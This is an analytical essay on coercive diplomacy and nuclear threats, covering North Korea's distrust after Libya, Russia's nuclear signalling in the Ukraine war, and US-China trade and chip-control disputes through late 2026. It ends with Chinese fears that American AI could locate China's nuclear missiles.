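North Korea usually cites Libya as its example of what happens to a state that disarms. In 2003, Libya's leader, Muammar Qaddafi, agreed to abandon his nuclear programme. According to *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, the invasion of Iraq had made him willing to consider it, but he suspected that the United States and Britain would disarm him and attack anyway. The two governments spent months reassuring him. They excluded officials who might have wrecked the deal and showed him what they had learned by spying on the smuggling network of A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani nuclear scientist.

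In 2011, NATO aircraft helped Libyan rebels overthrow Qaddafi, and the rebels killed him. Within days of the first air strikes, North Korea's foreign ministry called the 2003 bargain a trick to disarm Libya before invading it. By 2018, Libya was Pyongyang's main reason for distrusting American promises. When John Bolton, Trump's national security adviser, proposed a "Libya model" for North Korea that year, he meant the disarmament of 2003, but Pyongyang reacted furiously. Trump promised that Kim would stay in power if he made a deal and threatened that he would probably share Qaddafi's fate if he did not.

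Libya is an imperfect comparison. Qaddafi had centrifuge parts but no bomb, and NATO intervened eight years later because of an uprising. Iran also accepted limits on its nuclear programme in 2015 despite his fate. But Trump withdrew from the Iran agreement in May 2018, a month before he met Kim in Singapore. On 28 February 2026, Israel killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, with American support. Soon afterwards, according to DW, Kim cited the war on Iran in a speech to his parliament as proof that force overrides international norms, and again refused to trade disarmament for security guarantees. Nobody knows whether a bomb would have saved Qaddafi or Khamenei, but Kim has little reason to risk giving up his own.

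### The assurance dilemma

Pauly (2025), in *The Art of Coercion*, calls the underlying problem the assurance dilemma. The steps a coercer takes to make its threat more believable tend to make the target doubt that it will be spared if it complies. American threats have succeeded 18, 29 or 31 percent of the time, depending on how one counts, and Pauly thinks American strength is part of the reason the rate is low. An aircraft carrier off the Korean coast shows Kim that the United States can attack him now, but also that it could attack him after he disarmed.

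Hackers linked to North Korea faced the same problem when they were the ones making demands. In May 2017, they used the WannaCry virus to lock the files on 230,000 computers and demanded $300 to $600 from each victim. The threat was credible because the files were already locked. But the victims had no reason to think that paying would unlock them, and after a week only about 300 had paid.

The Toda Peace Institute's *Reassurance on the Korean Peninsula* distinguishes this kind of assurance from a general promise of goodwill, which a coercer is in no position to make. Pauly gives three reasons targets often doubt a coercer's assurances, and all three applied to North Korea.

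A coercer may tie several demands to the same punishment, so that meeting one brings no relief. A 2016 American law made even a suspension of sanctions on North Korea depend partly on steps against money laundering and better conditions in political prison camps, so a nuclear deal alone would not have met its terms. The Obama administration had avoided this problem with Iran by separating the nuclear sanctions from its sanctions over missiles and foreign policy.

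Someone else may also punish the target after the coercer is satisfied. Trump could not bind Congress or a later president to an agreement with North Korea, and he had just withdrawn from the nuclear deal that Obama had made with Iran.

Finally, a concession may reveal something that leads the coercer to demand more. American planners would have learned where to aim from a full list of warheads and sites. To avoid this problem, Pauly proposes that the coercer show the target what the coercer already knows, so that the target gives nothing away by admitting it. Trump revealed such knowledge when he brought up the second enrichment plant, but he apparently used it to ask for more, which probably made Kim more suspicious.

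Adding demands can be dangerous as well as ineffective. In 1941, Japan offered concessions to end the American oil embargo. According to *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, President Roosevelt responded with two more conditions in September and ten more demands in November. Japan's leaders concluded that the embargo would never end and attacked the United States, though their government's fanaticism and militarism surely contributed to that decision.

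Better assurances might still not have disarmed North Korea. Pauly's main cases are South Africa, Iraq, Libya and Iran, and only South Africa ever had nuclear weapons. His evidence also gives some support to a simpler explanation, that coercion fails when the demand is too large. When the demand is to give up an arsenal, it is hard to tell whether the demand is too large or the assurances are too weak, because the weapons are Kim's guarantee against attack and a promise would have to protect him as well as they do. *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* argues that the credibility of such promises depends on the coercer's power and its reputation for restraint. Washington won't weaken itself to reassure Kim, and it would need years to earn that reputation.

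### When nuclear states say they would use their weapons

In September 2022, North Korea passed a law on the use of its nuclear weapons. Kim said it drew an "irretrievable line" so that nobody could bargain over them, according to DW's *N. Korea threatens nuclear strikes if 'provoked'* (2022). CSIS's *North Korea States It Will Never Give Up Nuclear Weapons* lists five conditions for using them:

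- an attack with nuclear or other weapons of mass destruction, or signs that one is imminent
- an actual or imminent attack of any kind on the leadership or the nuclear command
- an actual or imminent deadly attack on important strategic targets
- a military need to stop a war from spreading and seize the initiative
- a catastrophic crisis that threatens the state's existence and the people's safety

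The previous law, from 2013, dealt mainly with attacks by other nuclear states. Davenport (2022) reports in *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law* that the new law also covers an attack that endangers the nuclear command system. In that case, it requires a strike "automatically and immediately" under a plan made in advance.

Other nuclear states have made narrower or vaguer declarations. Russia revised its *Fundamentals of State Policy on Nuclear Deterrence* in November 2024. Pakistan has never published a full doctrine, but Khalid Kidwai, the general in charge of its nuclear planning, described its conditions for using nuclear weapons to two Italian researchers in 2002. China has promised since 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first under any circumstances.

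| Declaration | Attack on leaders | Threat to the state's survival | Attack on nuclear forces |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea, 2022 | Yes | Yes | Yes for their command; the weapons probably count as "strategic targets" |
| Russia, 2024 | Not by name | Yes, if a conventional attack critically threatens sovereignty or territory | Yes, if an attack on key sites would disrupt nuclear retaliation |
| Pakistan, 2002 | No | Yes | No, but the loss of much of its army or air force counts |
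| China, since 1964 | No | No | No, unless the attack is nuclear |

Kidwai's list also included India taking a large part of Pakistan's territory, strangling its economy or destabilising it politically. Russia's 2020 policy had required that a conventional attack threaten the state's existence, so the 2024 wording lowered the threshold.

These declarations are weak evidence of what a government would do. A state that expects to lose a conventional war has good reason to exaggerate how readily it would use nuclear weapons. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons when Ukraine attacked its nuclear-capable bombers in 2025, although its declaration arguably covered such attacks. Conversely, nobody can be sure that China would keep its no-first-use promise if it were losing a war. Davenport doubts that the 2022 law would restrain Pyongyang if it wanted to change its policy. The law includes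 a promise not to share nuclear technology, but North Korea has helped other countries' illicit programmes before.

Kim's threat to retaliate for an attack on the leadership is still more believable than most of the other threats on the list. If he were about to die in an attack, he would have little left to lose by retaliating, whereas firing first to "seize the initiative" could bring about his own destruction.

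A counterstrike might not happen "automatically". Under Article 89 of the revised constitution, Kim may delegate the authority for a nuclear counterstrike to the Nuclear Forces Command, so officers would probably still have to decide to fire. Bulin, in *North Koreaʼs constitution includes a mechanism for an automatic nuclear strike*, thinks the changes were probably a response to the American capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026 and the killing of Khamenei. But according to 38 North's *Quick Take* (2026), it is highly likely that Article 89 only put existing practice into the constitution. The capture and the killing may have given Pyongyang a reason to advertise the plan, and it published the constitution's full text in November, according to Reddy (2026), in *North Korea posts text of revised constitution, confirming Kim’s expanded powers*. Any such plan adds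 to the danger of a false alarm, as the pressure to use weapons before losing them did in China in 1969.

### From disarmament to a limit on tests

Kim's position has strengthened since 2017. His long-range missiles then needed fuelling on the launch pad, where an enemy might find and destroy them before launch. He now has solid-fuel missiles that crews can launch from vehicles. Han (2026), in *North Korea's Nuclear Doctrine*, gives an estimate of 60 to 100 weapons and says the country could make material for 7 to 18 more a year. Trump spoke of 57 nuclear weapons in August 2026 and 112 nuclear missiles in October. In 2019, Kim had offered to dismantle the Yongbyon nuclear site. In autumn 2026, North Korea finished the outside of a new extension to its enrichment plant there, according to Fakti.bg's *Kim Jong-un calls for broader deployment of tactical nuclear weapons*.

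Sanctions have also lost much of their force. Kim has earned Russia's support by sending shells and missiles for its war in Ukraine, and his hackers steal large amounts of cryptocurrency. In 2024, Russia vetoed the renewal of UN monitoring of sanctions evasion.

American officials have struggled even to get Kim to read a letter. According to Mint, officials waited outside North Korea's UN mission in New York and pushed a letter from Trump into a diplomat's hands. The diplomat later tossed it, unopened, in front of an American representative. Before Trump's trip to Asia in November 2026, officials discussed formally ending the Korean War and dropping the call for dismantlement from a statement, in return for limits on nuclear and missile tests. Kim set conditions that Washington could not accept. Jang reports in *Trump denies Kim snub as he signals openess to talks* that Trump denied that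 Kim had snubbed him and said denuclearisation would still be a key topic in any talks.

A limit on tests would be a much smaller demand. Kim could stop testing and keep every weapon, and outsiders could detect a nuclear explosion or a missile launch much more easily than a hidden warhead. South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, wants to begin with a freeze because he thinks aiming for denuclearisation now "guarantees that nothing will be accomplished", as Korea JoongAng Daily's *Trump floats Kim Jong-un meeting, but Korean envoy sees no concrete progress* reports. Critics fear a freeze would amount to accepting the arsenal, which is roughly what Kim wants. He has also made it harder for himself to settle for less. On 25 November, he said he would treat any attempt to deny the country's nuclear status as "a declaration of war", according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *North's Kim inspects nuclear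 material sites*.

### What Washington did deter

Washington has had more success with threats meant to deter Kim from starting a war, which he can heed without giving anything up. Since 2017, North Korea has neither invaded South Korea nor used a nuclear weapon. After the 2022 law, the United States and South Korea promised an "overwhelming and decisive response" to any nuclear attack, and South Korea's defence ministry warned that the regime would "enter a path of self-destruction" (Whong 2022).

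It is impossible to know whether Kim Jong Un would have attacked without the American threats. They did not stop him from testing missiles or arming Russia. He has not tested a nuclear weapon since 2017, but he carried out the 2017 test despite American threats and may not have needed another.

Han expects deterrence to become harder. He thinks Kim now wants to use short-range nuclear weapons to coerce South Korea while his long-range missiles make Washington hesitate to intervene. As evidence, he cites exercises that simulate nuclear strikes on South Korean airbases and ports. But a state preparing to repel an invasion might hold the same exercises, and the 2022 law also gives the nuclear forces that mission. If Han is right, Kim would be the one making demands, and his target would have an ally whose arsenal he cannot destroy.

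## Russia since 2022: both kinds of threat in one war

Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022 and has made nuclear threats ever since, against a neighbour that has no nuclear weapons but gets arms from countries that do. Moscow wanted to deter NATO from entering the war and to compel Western governments to stop arming Ukraine. Those governments wanted to deter Russia from using a nuclear weapon and to compel it to end the invasion. Comparing threats within one war has an advantage over comparing Berlin with Cuba, because the countries, the arsenals and most of the leaders stay the same.

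| Who made the threat | Aim | Kind of threat | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | Keep NATO forces out of the war | Deterrence | They have stayed out |
| Russia | Keep tanks, fighters and long-range missiles from reaching Ukraine | Deterrence | They arrived late |
| Russia | Keep Ukraine from attacking land that Russia claims | Deterrence | Ukraine attacked it |
| Russia | End Western arms supplies | Compellence | Supplies slowed but continued |
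| Russia | Make Ukraine withdraw from four regions | Compellence | Ukraine has refused |
| The West | Prevent the invasion | Deterrence | Russia invaded |
| The West | Prevent the use of nuclear weapons | Deterrence | Russia has not used them |
| The West | End the invasion | Compellence | The war continues |

None of the three compellent threats has achieved its aim, but three of the five deterrent threats failed too. The two that may have worked were meant to prevent actions the other side had little wish to take anyway.

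### What Russia threatened and what it got

On the day of the invasion, President Vladimir Putin warned anyone who got in Russia's way of consequences "such as you have never seen in your entire history". Minic (2025), in *Russia's Nuclear Deterrence Put to the Test by the War in Ukraine*, credits the speech with helping to keep Western armies out, but notes that Washington had already said it would not send troops. The Russian arsenal probably did more than the speech, since American leaders already knew about it. Russia has also been careful, attacking Western arms shipments only after they have crossed into Ukraine, according to Kritik Bakis' *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence* (2026). It came closest to breaking this pattern in September 2025, when it sent about twenty drones towards Poland, which Minic sees as a warning against further military aid.

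Putin's next threat failed at once. On 26 February 2022, Western governments decided to freeze Russian assets and cut several Russian banks off from SWIFT, the international payments network. The next day, Putin put Russia's strategic nuclear forces on special alert, citing "hostile economic measures", which were not grounds for a nuclear threat under Russian doctrine. The sanctions stayed in place despite the alert.

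Moscow's threats about weapons included both deterrence, when it warned against sending something Ukraine did not yet have, and compellence, when it demanded an end to shipments already under way. In September 2022, the Russian foreign ministry's spokeswoman called long-range missiles a "red line". Officials issued similar warnings about German tanks in early 2023 and about F-16 fighters that July. Ukraine eventually received all three. Minic finds that the threats slowed Western aid but never stopped it.

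Western governments got past these warnings by increasing their aid a little at a time. No single delivery was worth a nuclear war to Moscow, just as a few minor posts at Kargil might not have been worth a fight to India. The delays still helped Russia, because a tank that arrives a year late may miss the battle Ukraine needed it for. But Western governments also hesitated over cost, training and their own stocks, so it is hard to say how much of the delay the threats caused.

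Each arms delivery that Russia left unpunished made its next warning easier to ignore. Russian military theorists had advised keeping the head of state in the background so that he could back away from a threat, but Putin made many of the threats himself. In November 2024, Moscow tried to repair its credibility by broadening its nuclear doctrine and firing a new missile, the Oreshnik, at Ukraine without a nuclear warhead. It still notified Washington thirty minutes before the launch.

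### The autumn of 2022

Voice of America counted 135 Russian nuclear threats between the invasion and December 2024. Perkovich (2026), in *How to Assess Nuclear 'Threats' in the Twenty-First Century*, considers only one of them serious. He calls most of the rest allusions, reminders that Russia has nuclear weapons and that nuclear war would be horrible. They came with no clear demand and no preparations to fire.

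The exception came in September 2022, when Russia was losing. Ukrainian troops were routing the Russians in the Kharkiv region and pressing them around Kherson. On 21 September, Putin promised to defend Russia's territorial integrity with every weapon it had, adding, "This is not a bluff." Nine days later, he annexed four Ukrainian regions, including land his army did not hold. American intelligence secretly told President Biden that Russia was up to 50 percent likely to use nuclear weapons if its lines collapsed and its hold on Crimea was in doubt.

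The United States, Britain and France threatened to retaliate with conventional weapons against Russian forces in Ukraine. American officials avoided any hint of a nuclear response and seem to have preferred to leave the details vague. *We know you are contemplating the use of tactical nuclear weapons*, a second-hand account by The National Security Desk, reports that the defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, told his Russian counterpart, "I don't make threats." Western governments also recruited countries whose support Moscow needed. China and India put public pressure on Putin, and in November the G20 group of major economies declared the use or threat of nuclear weapons "inadmissible".

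Washington also offered some assurance. General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, asked his Russian counterpart, Valery Gerasimov, what would lead Russia to use nuclear weapons. Gerasimov named a threat to the regime, an attack with weapons of mass destruction and "catastrophic battlefield losses". Milley told him that none of these would happen, which was a bold promise because Ukraine was trying to inflict such losses. Minic suspects that Gerasimov exaggerated the danger so that Washington would restrain Kyiv. If so, a conversation meant to prevent nuclear use also gave Moscow a chance to compel Washington.

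By late October, Putin was saying that Russia had no need to use nuclear weapons. In November, his army withdrew from the city of Kherson, which he had annexed six weeks earlier.

### What non-use can prove

The war does not prove that the West deterred a nuclear attack, because the American estimate depended on a collapse that never came. The Russians left Kherson in fairly good order, and Ukraine did not get near Crimea. Minic thinks Moscow never really intended to use nuclear weapons in this war. It did not carry out a nuclear test or visibly move warheads out of central storage, steps its own theorists recommended for a serious warning. Perkovich is less sure, because he has heard vague hints that American intelligence detected some preparations.

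In November 2026, Dmitry Medvedev, a former president who is now deputy head of Russia's Security Council, said that Russia had held back from using nuclear weapons for "lack of a direct necessity", as quoted in Indian Defense News' *Russian Leader Medvedev Warns of Possible Nuclear Strike* (2026). That does not settle why Russia held back, since he would hardly have admitted to being frightened. Russia may also have held back because a single nuclear missile fired as a demonstration might never have reached its target. Ukraine's air defences have intercepted around 83 percent of Russian missiles on an average day.

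The absence of a nuclear attack can be weak evidence that Western threats worked, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that the threats were strong enough to stop nine planned nuclear attacks out of ten, or so weak that they would stop only one in ten. If there was a 20 percent chance that Russia would have attacked without any threats, seeing no attack raises the observer's confidence that the threats were strong from 50 percent to just 54 percent. If there was a 50 percent chance, confidence rises to 63 percent. Someone who doubts that Russia ever meant to attack therefore learns almost nothing about deterrence from the autumn of 2022. Likewise, the absence of a NATO army is weak evidence for Russia's claim to have kept one out, because NATO probably would not have sent one anyway.

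### The strike on the bombers

On 1 June 2025, Ukraine attacked part of Russia's nuclear forces in a raid it called Operation Spider's Web. Its security services had hidden short-range drones in cargo trucks near air bases as far away as the Amur region, on the Chinese border. Operators launched the drones remotely over Russia's mobile phone network. By Ukraine's count, the drones hit 41 aircraft, including some that Russia uses for nuclear command and control, and destroyed at least ten strategic bombers.

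Russia's 2024 doctrine arguably allowed it to respond with nuclear weapons. Instead, it launched 400 drones and 40 missiles at Kyiv, none of them nuclear.

Accounts differ on whether Moscow made a nuclear threat after the raid. Kritik Bakis describes no new open threats. But according to Minic, the Kremlin explicitly warned the Trump administration of a "nuclear confrontation", and alarmed American officials distanced themselves from the raid. If that is right, Moscow won a small concession from Washington with the kind of threat that had failed to stop Kyiv.

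The raid shows that a government may not enforce a stated red line even after a large and deliberate attack. Moscow had reserved the right to respond with nuclear weapons but had not promised to do so. Ukraine had already learned this in August 2024, when it seized part of Russia's Kursk region, an obvious breach of the territorial integrity that Putin had sworn to defend. Minic concludes that Moscow decides how to respond according to the circumstances and did not feel weak enough to need nuclear weapons. He thinks it would show real willingness to use them only if, all at once, Ukraine were close to retaking somewhere like Crimea, Ukrainian incursions and long-range strikes were out of control, and the Kremlin had run out of other ways to recover.

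Ukraine's raid on Russia's bombers does not show that a state can safely attack a rival's nuclear forces. Russia had been using these bombers to fire non-nuclear missiles at Ukraine, so it could treat the raid as part of the conventional war. Its submarines and land-based missiles were unharmed, so it could still have retaliated against anyone. Ukraine also had no nuclear weapons to follow up with. If the United States had carried out the same raid, Russian leaders might have taken it for the start of a disarming strike, like the one Chinese leaders expected from Moscow in 1969.

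Schelling's warning about Russian roulette applies here too. If each such raid carried a 5 percent chance of a nuclear response, an attacker would usually see none, but the chance of at least one after ten raids would be about 40 percent.

### Sanctions, weapons and a fifty-day deadline

Western governments had threatened sanctions to deter the invasion. When that failed, they relied on much the same sanctions to end it, as Quillette (2022) observed a month into the war. Putin had invaded despite the threat, and retreating soon became harder for him than not invading would have been, because he had lost thousands of soldiers and declared the captured land Russian. To change his mind, the sanctions had to hurt much more than he had expected.

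The sanctions did hurt Russia. Russian military writers whom Minic cites call their effect on the country's military position "serious" and complain that they make advanced equipment difficult to produce. One wants them lifted completely in any settlement over Ukraine. Western weapons have done more to limit what Russia could take, but they work largely as brute force, because they help Ukraine hold or recover land whatever Putin decides.

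President Trump made a plainer demand on 14 July 2025, when he gave Russia fifty days to make peace. Otherwise, he would impose 100 percent tariffs on countries that kept buying Russian exports, according to investingLive (2025). The United States traded too little with Russia for a tariff on Russian goods to matter much, so the threat was aimed at Russia's customers. India, China and Turkey were buying about 60 percent of Russia's crude oil exports.

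On 28 July, Trump cut the deadline to "10 or 12 days", and the next day he set it at ten, which meant 8 August. He undercut the threat almost immediately. CBS News' *Trump gives Russia 10 days to reach ceasefire agreement with Ukraine* quotes him as saying he didn't know whether the tariffs would affect Russia, because Putin probably wanted to keep the war going.

Medvedev called the ultimatum a step towards war between Russia and the United States and alluded to Russia's ability to strike back after a nuclear attack. Putin was more polite but responded with a demand of his own. He met Trump's envoy, Steve Witkoff, and reportedly offered to stop fighting if he got Ukraine's eastern regions, according to The Kyiv Independent.

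The deadline passed without new sanctions, the Washington Examiner reported in *Trump's Russia sanction deadline comes and goes with a whimper*. On the same day, Trump announced that he would meet Putin in Alaska. He then threatened "very severe consequences" if Putin did not agree there to stop the war. They met on 15 August without reaching a ceasefire, and Trump again held off on sanctions. He also stopped demanding a ceasefire first and began to seek a full peace deal, which was Putin's position (Tandon, 2025, *Trump moves away from Ukraine war ceasefire demand and seeks peace deal*).

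Trump carried out his tariff threat only against India. On 30 July, he announced a 25 percent tariff on Indian goods and an extra "penalty" for buying Russian energy and arms, according to the National Security Journal. A week later, he set the penalty at another 25 percent. After the Alaska summit, he put off any decision on China, saying that he might have to consider tariffs "in two or three weeks", according to NTD's *Trump Pauses Tariff Threats on China Following Putin Summit* (2025). Russia had conceded nothing except Putin's attendance at the summit, which ended some of his isolation. Within a week, Russian forces struck an American-owned factory in Ukraine. By Minic's account, the administration responded by hinting that Putin might not be invited to the World Cup. In October, more than two months after the deadline, Washington did sanction Russia's two largest oil companies, Rosneft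 and Lukoil.

Trump's ultimatum had a date and a penalty, and it avoided Khrushchev's mistake of allowing half a year. It was weak because carrying it out would have meant starting a trade fight with China and India over a war that mattered far more to Putin than to Trump. Russia's nuclear weapons played only an indirect part. They help explain why Washington chose tariffs over force, but they did not prevent it from imposing the tariffs. The episode did not prove that economic pressure was useless, because Trump had not tried a tougher crackdown on the tankers carrying Russian oil, which an expert cited by Ma (2025) thought would cripple Putin's war effort.

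### Abu Dhabi and the American hurry

The war with Iran interrupted the peace talks for eight months in 2026. They resumed in Abu Dhabi on 10 and 11 November, and the Ukrainian negotiator Davyd Arakhamia said a deal was possible before the New Year, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian negotiator says peace talks with Russia could produce a deal* (2026). The sides agreed in principle to exchange 1,000 prisoners each.

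Russia had not changed its position on the main issues. Dixon's *The current approach to peace talks won't end Russia's war in 2027* lists the same demands that Russia had made in Istanbul the year before. Ukraine would have to renounce NATO membership, demilitarise and surrender four regions, including land that Russian troops have failed to capture. Dixon is a harsh critic of the talks and regards them as a Kremlin trap, but even someone more hopeful would struggle to find a territorial concession that four years of sanctions have produced.

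This time, the Americans seem to be short of time. Glavred's Ukrainian article *Трамп поспішає укласти мир до січня, Путін вимагає Донбас* cites a Financial Times report that they expected a deal by early January 2027, when the Democrats take control of Congress. Trump denies having any deadline. One European official said that the Americans were in a hurry and Putin was not. A mediator in a hurry will tend to press whichever side it can move, which is probably Ukraine because it depends on American support and Russia does not.

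There are already signs of this. In December 2025, after weeks of talks with Washington, President Volodymyr Zelensky published a draft settlement that raised the possibility of a free economic zone in the part of the Donbas, in eastern Ukraine, that his army still held. Both armies would pull back from the zone, but Ukrainians would first have to approve the idea in a referendum, according to Soha's *Tổng thống Ukraine đã phá vỡ một thỏa thuận "béo bở*. If Russia ever gets Ukraine to withdraw from land Russia has not conquered, American pressure on Kyiv may have more to do with it than Russian nuclear threats.

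Moscow still makes those threats. In mid-November 2026, Putin, Trump and Xi Jinping signed a declaration that nuclear war cannot be won and should never be fought. The following week, Medvedev claimed that NATO and Ukraine had already crossed the threshold for a Russian nuclear strike (Sanders, 2026, *Putin ally warns NATO has crossed Russia's nuclear strike red line*). The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, thinks he wanted Western governments to make Ukraine stop its drone and missile strikes inside Russia (OBOZ.UA, *"Сигнал" для Запада*). Ukraine has carried out such strikes for years, so this was another compellent demand. The institute saw no sign that Russia was preparing to back it up.

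On 25 November, a Russian deputy foreign minister said that nobody yet knew when the next round of talks would be (Report, *Ukraine, Russia, US and Europe could hold talks before Christmas*, 2026). Marco Rubio, the American secretary of state, has publicly doubted that Russia is serious about peace. But he also said that Washington would keep negotiating (Hyatt, *Marco Rubio casts doubt on Russian seriousness in peace talks, WSJ reports*, 2026), which gave Moscow little reason to hurry.

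## The United States and China since 2022: chips, rare earths and fear for the arsenal

The United States and China were observing a truce in their trade war in August 2025, when Trump punished India for buying Russian oil but put off any decision about China. The United States designs the best AI chips and has most of the leading AI models, while China has a growing nuclear arsenal. Their dealings since 2022 are the nearest real case of an AI leader pressing a nuclear-armed rival. The comparison is loose, because the American lead is far short of a decisive strategic advantage and neither government has made a nuclear threat over chips or trade.

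Washington has used export controls to keep advanced chips out of China and tariffs to get concessions from it. American officials can refuse to license a chip no matter what Beijing decides, but a tariff meant to win concessions works only if Beijing makes them.

### Denying chips

In October 2022, the Biden administration restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines for making them, and it tightened the rules in 2023 and 2024. Denying China this technology is closer to brute force than to coercion, so it needs no deadline or assurance.

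Washington needs others to comply with its chip controls. Chinese companies can rent American chips in Southeast Asian data centres, and *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) describes suspicions that a Singapore-based company diverted Nvidia chips to China. On 16 November 2026, the Commerce Department issued a rule on remote access. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier now needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives a Chinese company more than a set amount of computing power, equivalent to roughly 760 of Nvidia's H200 chips. The rule can also cover chips already in place if the data centre later takes on such a customer. Enforcing it depends on data-centre owners in countries like Malaysia and Brazil finding out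 who their customers really are.

In December 2025, Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200 to China in return for a quarter of the revenue, and it is still the best chip China is allowed to buy. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, says in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* that China has ordered few H200s while it tries to build its own chips, and that it is probably many years behind. He was defending American policy, so his estimate may be biased in its favor. But if orders are as low as he says, Beijing may prefer using worse chips for now to depending on a supplier that could cut it off.

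The controls also led China to retaliate. In December 2024, after Biden widened them, it banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which are used in semiconductors and weapons, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026).

### The tariffs of 2025

Trump raised tariffs on Chinese goods by 10 percentage points in February 2025 and by another 10 in March, demanding that China do more to stop the trade in chemicals used to make fentanyl. In April, he added a much larger "reciprocal" tariff, citing the American trade deficit. China matched it, and within days the new tariffs came to 145 percent on Chinese goods and 125 percent on American goods, rates that most trade could not have survived for long.

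China also began requiring export licences for seven rare-earth elements and magnets containing them. Manufacturers need rare-earth metals for the strong magnets in car motors, missiles and fighter aircraft, and China refines most of the world's supply. Some foreign carmakers ran short within weeks.

The two governments agreed in Geneva in May to cut their tariffs for 90 days. Washington soon accused Beijing of holding back rare earths and stopped sales of chip-design software to China. After talks in London in June, both sides eased these restrictions. In July, Washington also let Nvidia resume sales of the H20, a weaker chip that it had blocked in April, and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, linked the decision to the talks on rare earths. The administration had started to use its chip controls for bargaining as well as for denying China the technology.

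The truce nearly collapsed that autumn. On 29 September, the Commerce Department extended its export restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on its blacklist. On 9 October, China broadened its rare-earth controls to cover foreign products containing even small amounts of Chinese material. Trump threatened an additional 100 percent tariff from 1 November, but he and Xi Jinping agreed on a new truce in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October.

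| Agreement | What Washington gave | What Beijing gave |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2025 | Cut its new tariffs from 145 to 30 percent | Cut its new tariffs from 125 to 10 percent and promised to suspend other retaliation |
| London, June 2025 | Agreed to lift its curbs on chip-design software | Agreed to approve more rare-earth exports |
| Busan, October 2025 | Cut its new tariffs to 20 percent and suspended the ownership rule for a year | Suspended the October rare-earth controls and the ban on gallium and other metals for a year, and promised soybean purchases and action on fentanyl chemicals |

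Most of what Beijing gave was an end to its own retaliation, although the exchanges appear even. The soybean purchases it promised, 25 million tonnes a year, were close to what China had bought before the dispute. China's action on fentanyl chemicals was the clearest case of Washington getting something it had demanded at the start.

Washington kept 20 percentage points of new tariffs, so if Trump mainly wanted revenue or fewer Chinese imports, he got some of both without Chinese consent. But the tariffs did badly as an attempt to compel China. The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026) reports that Beijing's export controls helped press Washington to back down. Falling American share and bond prices in April also pushed Trump to back down, so the rare earth controls were probably not the only cause.

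### Why China could push back

The Chinese licences came close to Schelling's ideal of a compellent action, in which the harm grows until the target complies, then stops. Officials could grant or withhold them one at a time. Rare earths earn China little compared with the value of the cars and weapons that need them, so China gave up little revenue by withholding them. China's demand was also modest, since Washington could meet it by going back to something like its earlier tariffs. China also dominates the production of other materials. According to US Geological Survey estimates cited by The Straits Times, it produces 99 percent of the world's low-purity gallium and about 80 percent of its natural graphite.

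Nuclear weapons played no visible part in the dispute over chips and rare earths. They are one reason nobody considers taking Chinese mines by force, but China would have had the same hold over the supply of magnets without them, and the American lead in AI did nothing to replace those magnets. Washington also didn't ask for anything close to China's core interests, so the dispute provides little evidence of how Beijing would respond to the larger demands that a country with a stronger lead in AI might make.

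China's hold on the magnet supply may weaken as buyers look elsewhere. *US-China-Handelsfrieden* (2026) reports that American defence contractors are barred from buying Chinese-made magnets from 1 January 2027. It also reports that China exported a record 41,892 tonnes of magnets between January and August 2026, but that only 9.6 percent went to the United States, the lowest share in the series. The share may be low because American buyers are finding other suppliers, but Beijing may also be holding magnets back. *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (2026) reports that American officials complain that rare-earth deliveries are short of what China promised.

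### A truce renewed two months at a time

In February 2026, the US Supreme Court struck down most of Trump's 2025 tariffs. Washington therefore lost much of its leverage over Beijing for a reason unrelated to China's actions.

The truce continued anyway, but in short extensions. In September, Bessent announced that the arrangement due to expire on 10 November would run until 10 January 2027, according to *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026). He said China was buying the soybeans it had promised but was behind on a pledge to buy $17 billion of other American farm goods. On 24 November, China extended its suspension of the ban on gallium and the other metals to 27 January but kept its ban on selling such goods to American military users, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). With pauses this short, each government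 can quickly renew its threat if the other breaks its word. But a company planning a factory can't rely on getting its materials, and neither government has much reason to dismantle its controls.

The chip rule of 16 November tested the truce. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures, saying the rule violated understandings between the two leaders. Eight days later, the ministry extended the pause on the metals ban. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist quoted in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, thinks Beijing needs to stop further American controls but would end the truce if it brought back its own controls on rare earths. Those controls had worked in 2025, but using them again could bring back the tariffs.

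On 25 November, Washington proposed a 20 percent tariff on China to replace some of the tariffs the court had struck down. The rate could double if American officials decide China is not engaging "adequately", according to ETV Bharat's *China And Other US Trading Partners Hit Back At Trump's New Tariff* (2026). Khrushchev's Berlin note also demanded an "adequate" agreement, and the vague word let the West stall. This time Washington will decide what is adequate, so Beijing can't know how to avoid the higher rate. Fakti.bg's *New US Tariffs Threaten Truce with China* (2026) reports that the new tariffs may take effect in February or March 2027. In early December 2026, they were still a proposal, and the two countries had not set a date for the tariff cuts they had agreed to make on $30 billion of each other's goods.

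### What Chinese researchers fear

On 23 November 2026, the New York Times published a review of more than 100 recent studies by Chinese military and civilian researchers. The review's main finding was that military researchers fear American AI could help find and strike the missiles China would need to retaliate, as summarised in *China’s military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (Stanciuc, 2026).

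Two researchers at China's Academy of Military Sciences described a scenario in which AI cut the time for an American nuclear decision from between 15 and 30 minutes to 90 seconds or less. A faster decision could matter once the United States had spotted a missile, though it would not by itself find one. Gerald Brown, a former State Department analyst quoted in 聯合新聞網's *中國620枚核彈頭恐難保？*, says China worries that the United States could strike as soon as a weapon left its hiding place or started to move. A missile fired from American soil would still take about half an hour to arrive, and in that time a truck carrying the weapon at 40 kilometres an hour would travel 20 kilometres. The fear is more realistic if the United States can track the truck throughout or fire from much closer.

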